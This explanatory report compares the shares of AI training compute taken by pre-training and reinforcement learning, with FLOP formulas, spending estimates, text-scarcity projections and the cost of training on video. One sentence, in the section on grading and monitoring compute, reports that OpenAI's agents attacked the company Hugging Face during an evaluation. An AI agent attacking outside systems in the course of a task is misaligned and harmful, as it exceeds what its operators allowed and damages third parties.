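# Will pre-training or post-training take most AI training compute, and what could video data change?

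## How AI training compute is divided and counted

A large AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers. Developers train a general model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large, mostly unlabelled body of data, chiefly text. In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves and solves tasks. They show it examples of good answers and, increasingly, use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and developers adjust it according to a score for each attempt. Both stages use compute, meaning computing work, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication.

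People disagree about which stage will take most training compute in the coming years. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic together divide their compute. Pre-training falls from 67% of the total in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training, including RL, rises from 5% to 55%, though the figures for later quarters are projections. Some people expect RL to keep the larger share. Others expect pre-training to stay ahead or recover, partly because developers have made little use of the knowledge in video and other non-text data. A stage that uses little compute can still be essential.

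The split matters for forecasts of AI progress because forecasters often extrapolate total training compute, which can change unexpectedly when the balance between pre-training and post-training shifts. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 and still got better performance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, attributes the lower compute partly to the difficulty of scaling post-training quickly, since it requires a lot of testing and high-quality data that people must first design and collect. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* accounts for this shift, projecting that leading companies will move compute away from pre-training and towards post-training, synthetic data and research experiments. It projects that the leading company will use 20% of its compute to generate training data and 35% to run experiments.

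The split also affects chip demand, because RL spends much of its time generating text, which needs fast memory more than fast arithmetic. The effect on the whole chip market is limited, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research, training and serving of customers together used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The split also affects what data labs need, because pre-training needs more text, images or video, whereas RL needs environments, which are sets of tasks with the tools and scoring that a model needs to practise on them. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes the labs as "laser focused on scaling compute for RL", and a lab with that priority will want to buy environments.

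### The stages and what each one learns from

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the conventional sequence as pre-training, mid-training, supervised fine-tuning and RL. Pre-training works on tokens, which are pieces of words (or patches of an image or video). Given a stretch of text, the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, then learns from the token that actually came next. The data need no labels because they already contain the next token. Pre-training produces the base model.

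Mid-training, or continued pre-training, keeps the pre-training objective but replaces the general corpus with a smaller, curated one. Sources differ on whether to count it as pre-training or post-training, which makes their compute percentages harder to compare.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on demonstrations that pair an instruction with a good response. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but training corrects only its errors on the response. Many developers then add preference tuning. Lambert treats OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe as the canonical early form. In that recipe, people compared pairs of answers, a separate reward model learned to imitate their judgements, and RL trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

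The newer kind of RL uses a verifiable reward, a score given by a program that checks the model's work, such as whether a sum is correct or code passes a test. The model produces a complete attempt, called a rollout, and gets its score at the end. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a small version of the training pipeline using chess. During pre-training, their models got a correction on every token of human games. During RL, the models attempted puzzles and received a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right, and 0 otherwise, so a long chain of reasoning might yield one bit of feedback.

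OpenAI brought the word "post-training" into prominent public use with the release of GPT-4 in 2023, according to Lambert, and its contents have changed a good deal since. DeepSeek's R1 made large-scale RL the centrepiece in January 2025. Several 2026 recipes train a set of specialist models, each with its own RL, and then distil them into one. Anyone who wants to total the post-training compute of such a model has to decide whether the specialists count. (Some methods also mix the stages outright, and for those the division is partly a matter of labelling.)

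### Counting the arithmetic

When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass, which turns input into predictions, therefore costs about 2*N* FLOP per token for a model with *N* parameters. To learn from the token the model also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error, and this costs about twice as much again. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, combines the two into the standard rule for pre-training on *T* tokens:

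$$C_{\text{pre}} \approx 6NT$$

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens thus takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule is approximate because, for example, it omits the part of the attention mechanism's compute that grows with the length of the text, which is small for short passages but larger for very long rollouts. The same rule applies to supervised fine-tuning, which uses far fewer tokens.

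RL has an extra cost, because the model must write its own training data. Writing a token takes a forward pass, 2*N*. If the developer then trains on that token, the training software runs it through the model again, forwards and backwards, for another 6*N*. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) keeps the two token counts apart:

$$C_{\text{RL}} \approx 2N\,T_{\text{generated}} + 6N\,T_{\text{kept}}$$

If the developer keeps every rollout, the total comes to 8*N* per token. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses that figure, but counts only 6*N* for solutions that come from another model, since the learner uses no compute to generate them. Many algorithms also compare the learning model with a frozen reference copy to keep it from drifting too far from where it began. This comparison adds a forward pass, which brings the total to the 10*N* that Shen and colleagues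 use. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives 12*N* for a variant that recomputes, in another pass, the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens when it wrote them. Estimates for the same number of rollout tokens can therefore differ by half, from 8*N* to 12*N* per token.

The fraction of tokens kept for training matters more. If *k* is that fraction, generation takes 1/(1 + 3*k*) of the FLOP in the simple two-part formula, which is a quarter when every token is kept and half when a third are. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports a run of an 8-billion-parameter agent in which generation took 89% of the FLOP and training 11%, which implies that the training step used only about 4% as many tokens as the model read and wrote while producing rollouts. Hard problems increase generation's share. If a developer wants one correct solution to train on and the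 model succeeds once in fifty tries, the model writes about fifty attempts at 2*N* FLOP per token and trains on one at 6*N* FLOP per token.

When both stages run the same model, *N* cancels out and the comparison depends on token counts. If every rollout token takes 8*N* FLOP, RL matches pre-training compute once it has processed three-quarters as many tokens. For the 100-billion-parameter model above, that is 1.5 trillion rollout tokens. With 750 billion, RL would account for a third of the combined compute.

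Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which contain many parallel sub-networks ("experts") and send each token through only a few. For these models, *N* must count only the active parameters, those a given token passes through, because the idle experts do no computation. A model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, takes 6 × 50 billion FLOP per training token. An estimate based on all 1 trillion would be twenty times too high. The idle experts still occupy memory, so they affect the choice of chips.

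These formulas also cover only the model in training, so an estimate from rollout tokens alone will miss the compute used for grading and monitoring. Lambert says modern environments often use other language models to grade tasks that no program can check. He also cites an OpenAI figure that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute being monitored. The figure dates from August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

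### The Chinchilla balance

Before RL became expensive, the allocation question that occupied the field lay inside pre-training: should a developer with a fixed budget build a bigger model, or train a smaller one on more data? Researchers answered it with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs that predict a model's error from its size, data or compute. Kaplan and colleagues published influential ones in 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues revised the answer in 2022, in the work behind DeepMind's model Chinchilla, with the form

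$$L(N,T) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{T^{\beta}}$$

Here *L* is log-perplexity, the average prediction error per token on unseen data. *E* is the error that would remain no matter how large the model and its dataset became. The other two terms are the error added by having too few parameters and too few training tokens.

When *L* is minimised for a fixed budget *C* = 6*NT*, the best model size grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$ and the best number of tokens grows as $C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$. For text, α was about 0.34 and β about 0.28, which makes both exponents close to one half. With a hundredfold larger budget, the model should therefore be roughly ten times the size and train on roughly ten times the data. This led to a rule of thumb for text of 20 tokens per parameter. When Shen and colleagues refitted the formula to chess games, β rose to 0.68, and the best models over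 the range they tested used more than 20 tokens per parameter. The text ratio may therefore not carry over to video.

Developers have since moved away from the Chinchilla balance because it minimises the pre-trained model's error for a given pre-training budget but ignores the compute used afterwards. Every rollout token and every token served to a customer takes at least 2*N* operations, so a developer who expects to generate trillions of them does better with a smaller model and a longer pre-training run. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, a 2026 blackboard lecture by the chief executive of the chip company MatX, raises the possibility that RL has led developers to over-train models a hundredfold relative to the Chinchilla optimum. If that is roughly right, growth in RL has also increased the number of pre-training tokens, which makes it harder to argue that one stage is simply displacing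 the other.

### From FLOP to chip time and money

Someone who predicts that RL will "dominate" may mean its share of FLOP, chip-hours or spending. These measures can give different answers for the same model because utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a job achieves, is lower in RL than in pre-training.

Text generation is the main reason much of the chips' arithmetic capacity sits idle. AI Central's *The Inference Stack* (2026) explains that a model can read a prompt in parallel, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, but it writes one token at a time, and the chip must read all the active parameters from memory for each token. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the speed. Serving many requests at once uses more of the idle capacity, up to a point.

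Long tasks add to the problem. Lambert cites Microsoft AI's figures for a million rollouts from one day of a production run. The median rollout lasted 7 minutes for maths and science, and 93 minutes, with 249 turns, for software engineering. Long rollouts also use more memory, because the model has to keep a working record of everything so far.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a utilisation of 0.15 to 0.35 for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and 0.05 to 0.20 for RL. The midpoints are 0.25 and 0.125, so RL runs at half the efficiency. Take the model from before, with 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training and 6 × 10²³ FLOP of RL. On the Nvidia H800, with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, pre-training takes

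$$\frac{1.2\times10^{24}}{9.89\times10^{14}\times 0.25\times 3600}\approx 1.35\text{ million chip-hours}$$

and RL, with half the FLOP at half the utilisation, takes the same 1.35 million. At $2 an hour each stage costs about $2.7 million. RL has a third of the FLOP and half of the chip time and the money.

That result is sensitive to the assumptions. With pre-training at 0.35 and RL at 0.05, the same third of the FLOP takes 78% of the chip time, and with pre-training at 0.15 and RL at 0.20, it takes 27%. Denain and Wu are also not quite consistent. Their appendix gives the RL range as 0.01 to 0.10. At its midpoint, 0.055, with pre-training still at 0.25, RL would need only about 18% of the FLOP to fill half of the chip-hours. Any conversion from a share of FLOP to a share of cost is therefore rough.

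Spending is also not proportional to chip time if a developer runs rollouts on different hardware from the training step, and newer chips have made this more attractive. The Russian press report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes an Epoch index of how many agent requests the world's AI chips could serve at once. The index grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The index models potential capacity, and in a check against one real system, actual throughput was about half the prediction. Still, it suggests that peak FLOP has become a poor guide to how much RL a given stock of chips can support.

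### Final runs and the rest of research

These calculations cover only the final run, the training that produces the released model. Developers also use compute for small-scale trials, failed runs, synthetic data and models that they never release. Denain and Wu found that final runs accounted for 9.6% of research and development (R&D) compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that had to publish accounts because they listed on the stock market in January 2026.

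For the two Chinese firms, the denominator comes from those accounts and is $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai, each over a year. To estimate the numerator, Denain and Wu took the FLOP of each model the firm released, shifted the window by a quarter because spending precedes release, and converted FLOP to dollars as in the example above, with chips at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with random draws for utilisation, price and any undisclosed FLOP.

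The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video generator, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the firm's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That share is a lower bound because the denominator still includes the research spending on Hailuo.

The estimate for OpenAI is less certain. Epoch AI started from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The documents gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch guessed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research, for a total of $5 billion. The estimate for GPT-4.5 assumes a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. Even fairly large errors in these figures would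 not change the broad finding that most R&D spending goes to work other than final training runs. Final runs probably take a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

None of these figures shows how the final run divides between the stages, because Denain and Wu count pre-training and post-training together. For OpenAI's reasoning models, they assumed that RL used between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. Disclosures for particular models are better evidence of the split. The split in final runs may also differ from the split across all of a lab's R&D compute. For example, a lab might use 10% of a year's R&D compute on final runs, with 60% of that going to RL. If two-thirds of its other R&D compute went to pre-training, pre-training would take 64% of the total, even though RL took most of the compute in final runs.

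### Training compute and the compute that serves customers

Developers also use compute to run finished models for paying users, which is called inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's 2025 compute was split roughly evenly between R&D and inference, with R&D taking a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, and it derived the inference figure from Anthropic's reported revenue and profit margin. The Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai spent a much larger share on R&D. MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $38 million on inference in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $9 million in the first half.

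Training and inference are easy to confuse in RL, because generating a rollout and answering a customer are the same operation on the same kind of chip. A rollout counts as training compute because its purpose is to improve the model. Reports that "inference" is using a growing share of data-centre compute may therefore reflect more customer use, more RL, or both.

The SemiAnalysis estimate that Lambert reproduces measures shares of all compute at the two companies, including compute used to serve customers. As a share of the two training categories alone, pre-training falls from 93% in early 2024 to 11% in late 2026. Those percentages include both final runs and experiments, so they are not a forecast of what share of any one model's training will be RL.

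## The case that reinforcement learning will take the larger share

People who expect RL to take most training compute usually start from how little it took at first. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (SemiAnalysis, June 2025), Patel and Kourabi credited RL with the recent progress of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Yet labs at the time spent little on RL compared with pre-training and used only tens of thousands of chips for it. Patel and Kourabi expected labs to put many more billions of dollars into RL.

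Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made a similar point in a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI. He wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on the RL stage was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise the figure to hundreds of millions and then billions. A hundredfold increase from $1 million would bring RL spending to $100 million, only a tenth of a $1 billion budget, so for a while a lab could expand RL very quickly without cutting much else.

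Epoch AI has also estimated how much pre-training compute it would have taken to match the early gains. GPT-4o, from which OpenAI probably built its first reasoning model, o1, would have needed roughly nine times as much to match o1's score on GPQA diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. To get this figure, Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve relating the training compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their scores on the benchmark, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's training compute.

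Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models in its comparison most likely took less than 20% more training compute than the models they started from. If so, at most 0.2 units of RL matched the gain from eight extra units of pre-training, a ratio of at least 40 to 1. That ratio overstates the effect of RL, because o1 also thinks for longer when it answers, which takes extra compute on every query. To separate the two effects, Epoch AI used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking, and assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. Under that assumption, training and thinking time contributed about equally to a gain of around 10 (anything from 1 to 100 was plausible). About a tenth of the benchmarks it checked showed essentially no improvement, and benchmarks in general favour tasks with checkable answers, which suit RL. The first units of RL compute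 clearly brought large gains in maths and science for little compute, but the average gain from those units is a poor guide to the gain from the next ones.

### How soon RL could catch up

In May 2025 Epoch AI examined how long RL compute could keep growing at its early pace. OpenAI had shown a chart on which o3, released four months after o1, used ten times as much training compute as o1. The presenters did not explain what the compute axis counted. Epoch AI read it as RL compute because the earliest version of o1 on the chart scored around 25% on AIME, a difficult maths competition, with about one ten-thousandth of o3's compute. That score would be very unlikely if the axis showed total training compute. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months while total training compute grew about fourfold a year, RL compute would probably converge with the total by 2026.

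The sum is easy to check. Let *s* be RL compute as a fraction of total training compute at the start, and *m* the number of months RL takes to grow tenfold. The time in years until RL compute would equal the total is

$$t = \frac{\log_{10}(1/s)}{12/m - \log_{10}4}$$

If reinforcement learning starts at 1% and grows tenfold every four months, *t* is 2/(3 − 0.6) years, or about 10 months. If it starts at 10%, *t* is 5 months.

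| Starting share | Tenfold every 3 months | Tenfold every 4 months | Tenfold every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.1 months | 10.0 months | 13.3 months |
| 10% | 3.5 months | 5.0 months | 6.7 months |

Epoch AI knew little about RL's starting share, but a tenfold error in it moves the date when RL compute matches pre-training compute by at most seven months. It estimated that the RL for DeepSeek's R1 took roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which was about 20% of the pre-training compute of R1's base model but only 0.6% of a frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If RL starts at 0.6% in January 2025 and its compute grows tenfold every four months, it matches pre-training in 11 months. The growth rate is the weaker assumption because it comes from a single pair of models.

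RL compute is part of total training compute, so it can never exceed the total. Once RL has a sizeable share, it can grow faster than the total only by taking share from other kinds of training. At 25% of the budget, for example, its share can at most quadruple, and at the early pace that would take three months. After that, RL compute can grow only as fast as the lab's whole training budget, about fourfold a year.

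Convergence does not imply a majority for RL either. The formula gives the date on which RL would take the entire budget, so any real lab has to slow RL's growth before then to leave compute for pre-training. RL's share at that point depends on what an extra unit of compute returns in each stage, which the growth rates do not determine. If RL reaches 30% and the lab then runs short of good tasks, or finds that further RL is no longer worthwhile, both stages might grow fourfold a year from then on, and RL would stay at 30%. Epoch AI itself raised the shortage of suitable problems, and the philosopher Toby Ord has since argued that RL scaling is approaching its limits. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* discusses his claim.

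(Counting chip-hours instead of FLOP hardly affects the date. On the midpoint utilisation figures of Denain and Wu, RL growing at its early rate would go from half of the chip time to half of the FLOP in under a month.)

### Finite text and self-generated data

If pre-training could keep using compute as productively as before, a lab might well stop expanding RL at or below half of its training compute. The argument for a lasting RL majority therefore depends on pre-training reaching a limit, usually thought to be a shortage of good human text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, told the NeurIPS research conference in December 2024 that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end." According to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, he reasoned that compute keeps growing but data do not,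 because there is only one internet. He expected agents and synthetic data to come next. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* also treats the past exponential growth of training data as unsustainable. A shortage of text limits pre-training only if developers cannot use other data instead, such as video.

David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, give the most ambitious version of the data argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They say that in maths, coding and science, the knowledge models can extract from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit". They also doubt that any fixed procedure for making synthetic data will be enough, because an improving model soon outgrows it. An agent that learns from its own attempts gets harder and more relevant data as it improves. They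 expect such experience to eventually "dwarf" the human data used in today's systems.

Their main example is AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, and its RL algorithm then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. That is a thousand machine proofs for every human one, but the ratio doesn't directly measure FLOP. Silver and Sutton also chart the share of total effort and computation devoted to RL over the field's history, but they call the chart a sketch and it isn't based on measurements. They say RL dominated when researchers were building systems for Go and video games, lost ground when language models arrived, and is about to return.

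Even if experience comes to far exceed human data, RL may not take all the compute used to learn from it. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn continuously over months or years, with rewards from the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results. They also suggest giving the agent a world model, which predicts the effects of its actions and which it keeps updating as new observations arrive. Training a world model means learning to predict, so it would look more like pre-training than like today's RL. Learning that continues after release is also hard to classify as either pre-training or post-training.

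Today's language models can use a great deal of RL compute on few questions. Patel and Kourabi note that a developer may generate anywhere from a few to hundreds of rollouts, or attempts, per question, with no technical upper limit. Alibaba's Qwen team used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one stage of RL. If a model made 100 attempts at each of 4,000 questions and wrote 10,000 tokens per attempt, it would produce 4 billion tokens. That is 1/500 of the 2 trillion tokens that Epoch AI estimates for R1's RL, so the number of tasks still matters at large scale.

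In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, according to people on Twitter, companies now spent more compute on RL than on pre-training (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He again explained that rollouts are very long and the model learns relatively little from each one. People often cite his remark as evidence of a crossover, though *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) fairly calls its source vague. Sutskever said he would hesitate to call this scaling, and asked whether it was the most productive use of the compute. He thought value functions, which estimate partway through an attempt how well it is going, could make RL more efficient. The Decoder (2025) reports that he later clarified that scaling will keep delivering improvements, though "something important" will still be missing.

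### What customers pay for

Labs also have a commercial reason to favour RL. Customers will pay for an agent that fixes a fault in a large codebase or prepares a tax return, and RL lets a model practise the whole job. Patel and Kourabi describe such tasks as extremely valuable but hard to train on, partly because a single attempt can last for hours and the reward comes only at the end. Longer attempts would increase RL's share of compute, since they use more compute for each piece of feedback. A lab can also continue RL after releasing a model and sell the improved version without a new pre-training run. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* attributes the whole gain from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, to post-training on an unchanged base model.

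Labs have been buying the environments this requires. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of imitation websites for its agents to practise on, often at about $20,000 each. At that price, 300 would cost $6 million. These environments cost little compared with the compute a lab can use to train agents in them, and the lab can reuse them for later models.

Limited generalisation also increases the demand for RL compute. If practice at booking tickets did little to improve a model's accounting, a lab that wanted both skills would have to train each separately. Patel and Kourabi expect labs eventually to run RL across hundreds of specialised domains. But limited generalisation also makes each unit of RL less valuable, so it raises RL's share only where customers will pay for the particular skill.

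People often cite Scale AI, which supplies training data to labs, as evidence that the shift to RL has already happened. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes Chetan Rane, Scale's head of products for agents and RL environments. Rane said in February 2026 that RL featured in more than half of Scale's training work, up from "probably less than a quarter even six months ago". He added that RL needs much more compute than earlier kinds of training.

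The headline goes well beyond that figure. Suppose a lab spends 90% of its training FLOP on pre-training, using text it collects from the web without paying Scale. It hires Scale only for supervised fine-tuning demonstrations and RL environments. If the lab replaces some of the demonstrations with environments, RL can go from a quarter of Scale's work for it to half while pre-training still takes 90% of the FLOP. Rane also did not say whether he was counting projects, hours or revenue. Scale's clients may not be typical either, since Kourabi and Patel say that several labs mostly stopped using it after Meta absorbed much of the company. Scale also has a commercial interest in the idea, and has published its own post on the opportunities in Silver and Sutton's "era of experience". Rane's figure is decent evidence that labs are changing what they buy from contractors.

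### Using scattered chips

RL may also be able to use chips that pre-training cannot easily use. A pre-training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips at once, usually close together because they constantly exchange updates. A chip that generates rollouts can be somewhere else, because it needs only a recent copy of the model and can send back finished attempts. Patel and Kourabi point out that labs must own enough inference chips for their busiest hours, which leaves many idle at other times. They say at least one lab already uses its idle inference clusters to generate synthetic training data at almost no extra cost. Prime Intellect, a decentralised training company, has used RL to train a reasoning model, Intellect-2, on machines around the world.

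When the work is spread across sites, some chips wait for the slowest rollouts to finish, and every site needs the new parameters after an update. A lab can also use its idle chips to write synthetic text for pre-training instead of running RL. Patel and Kourabi wrote about what might happen to data centres "as RL dominates compute", but they still thought pre-training would need the largest sites, with several gigawatts of power.

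### The record since the projection

By January 2026, about when Epoch AI had expected convergence, labs differed widely. Kourabi and Patel estimated that Alibaba's Qwen team was spending around 5% as much compute on post-training as on pre-training. They thought the figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably below 5% at launch, and that Google had since raised it for Gemini 3 but was still behind other labs. The later SemiAnalysis estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic puts post-training far ahead of pre-training by late 2026. So convergence did not happen across the industry on the projected date, though RL may have overtaken pre-training at some of the biggest spenders. Most of these figures, both the low ones and the high ones, are one research firm's estimates.

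OpenAI is the best example for the RL case, but its circumstances were unusual. Kourabi and Patel say it built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training and RL alone drove 18 months of gains. Measurements that OpenAI published in late 2026 broadly fit this account. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that log-perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, although the larger GPT-4.5 did better. Base models began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and were much better by GPT-6.2. Kourabi and Patel had written in January that OpenAI had fixed its pre-training problems. RL therefore became so prominent at OpenAI partly because the company had been struggling to pre-train a better base model.

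Other labs may have been delaying large pre-training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling RL at Anthropic, as saying that a lab should be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to one. If labs were waiting for that reason, pre-training's low share in 2025 was partly due to timing.

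## The case that video and other unused data will keep pre-training larger

Some researchers who accept that human text is running short think developers can keep pre-training on video, images, audio and sensor records instead. In full, the argument for a larger pre-training share has four premises:

1. Developers will soon have used most of the good human text.
2. Video and other non-text data hold a great deal of knowledge that people never wrote down.
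3. Prediction, the method of pre-training, is the way to absorb that knowledge.
4. Absorbing it will take more compute than RL does.

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), from Meta and New York University, come close to holding all of the first three in *Beyond Language Modeling*. They call text "a lossy compression of reality" and train models to predict video frames alongside words. Midha and Song (2024) discuss an earlier version in *Beyond Language*, an episode of an investor's podcast. Jiaming Song, chief scientist of the video-generation company Luma, said there that people cannot write fast enough "to keep up with the demands of the scaling laws". Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs the start-up AMI, is the best-known advocate of learning from video. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he called for systems that learn from images, video, audio and scientific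 data, which developers of language models tend to ignore.

"Ignore" is too strong, because images already made up 10% to 40% of the training data of general models that handle both text and images, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in 2024. None of this settles the comparison with RL in the fourth premise. Tong and colleagues studied only pre-training.

### How much human text remains

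*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The effective stock excludes low-quality text and allows for several passes over the rest. The paper projects that language models will use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

A rough calculation gives a date inside that range. The largest known training sets in 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that training sets grow 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, a developer would reach 300 trillion tokens in 2027, after a twentyfold increase over three years. The stock of text grows only about 7% a year. Developers who over-train small models would run out sooner. Villalobos and colleagues projected that the text would run out in 2025 if models were over-trained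 a hundredfold, which the chip executive Reiner Pope thought possible.

These estimates have changed a lot. In 2022 the same group counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to use it all by 2024. They revised the figure after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than books and papers, and that models can train on the same text several times without much harm. The September 2025 update in *AI in 2030* kept the estimate for public text at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ tokens. None of the April to November 2026 research listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page revises it. Counting new human text is also getting harder. Pew Research Center cites a 2026 study that attributed 35% of new web material to AI.

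After running out of new text, developers could keep expanding pre-training by adding parameters while the text stays fixed. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could bring gains equivalent to as much as 100 times more compute before levelling off. The returns from pre-training would therefore fall gradually, giving developers time to find out whether video is a good substitute.

### What one pass over online video would cost

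Take one billion hours of video, which is 3.6 trillion seconds. If an encoder turns each second into 100 tokens, that makes 360 trillion tokens, a little more than the whole stock of text. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, one pass takes

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 3.6\times10^{14} \approx 2\times10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

At 1,000 tokens a second, a billion hours of video is 3.6 quadrillion tokens, and one training pass over them would take 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A frontier run took roughly 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2025. If the largest runs kept growing about fourfold a year, they reached about 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026. One pass over the video would then take between a fifth and twice the compute of a current frontier run, depending on how many tokens the encoder produces per second.

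The real stock of video is probably larger than a billion hours. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 14 billion YouTube videos with a mean length of 615 seconds, which comes to 8.6 trillion seconds, or 2.4 billion hours. It rounds this up to 10 trillion seconds for the whole internet because YouTube carries 7% of internet traffic. That is a weak reason, since a 7% share leaves room for several times as much video elsewhere.

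The number of tokens per second of video is much less certain. Epoch AI's central guess was 22, with a range of 2 to 290. Epoch started from an encoder that represents an image in 32 tokens, then scaled the figure down because that encoder's dictionary is smaller than a text model's. FLOP depend on how many tokens the model processes, so 32 would be the better number here. Tong and colleagues sampled one frame a second at 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 256 tokens if each frame is cut into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Meta's older Chameleon model used 1,024 tokens for an image. The table applies these figures to the 8.6 trillion seconds on YouTube, again with 100 billion active parameters.

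| Encoding of each second | Tokens per second | Total tokens | FLOP for one pass | FLOP if the developer discards 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of Epoch AI's range | 2 | 17 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI's central guess | 22 | 190 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
| One frame of 256 tokens | 256 | 2.2 quadrillion | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| One frame of 1,024 tokens | 1,024 | 8.8 quadrillion | 5.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
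| 24 frames of 256 tokens | 6,144 | 53 quadrillion | 3.2 × 10²⁸ | 6.3 × 10²⁷ |

Training on the same videos could take 0.2% of the compute of a 10²⁷ FLOP run or 32 times the compute of the whole run. The 80% in the last column comes from Epoch AI's high-end scenario and is based on how web text is filtered. Nobody has shown that it suits video. The scenario also includes ten passes over the remaining 20% of the data, which takes twice the compute of one pass over the unfiltered data.

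Epoch AI expects encoders to need fewer tokens per image as they improve, which would lower the compute needed for each hour of video. But a developer can reduce that compute only so far before losing the information that makes video worth training on. A cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a desk, so at one frame a second the model will usually see the cup on the desk and then the pieces on the floor. If the knowledge missing from text is about how things move, a developer may have to use the more compute-intensive settings in the lower rows of the table.

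Claims about video tokens need care for the same reason. The podcast's page says Luma's Dream Machine learned from video equivalent to "hundreds of trillions of tokens". Training even a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 trillion tokens would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the compute of the largest pure vision model in Epoch AI's database that year. The figure was more likely converted from hours or bytes of video than counted from tokens the model processed.

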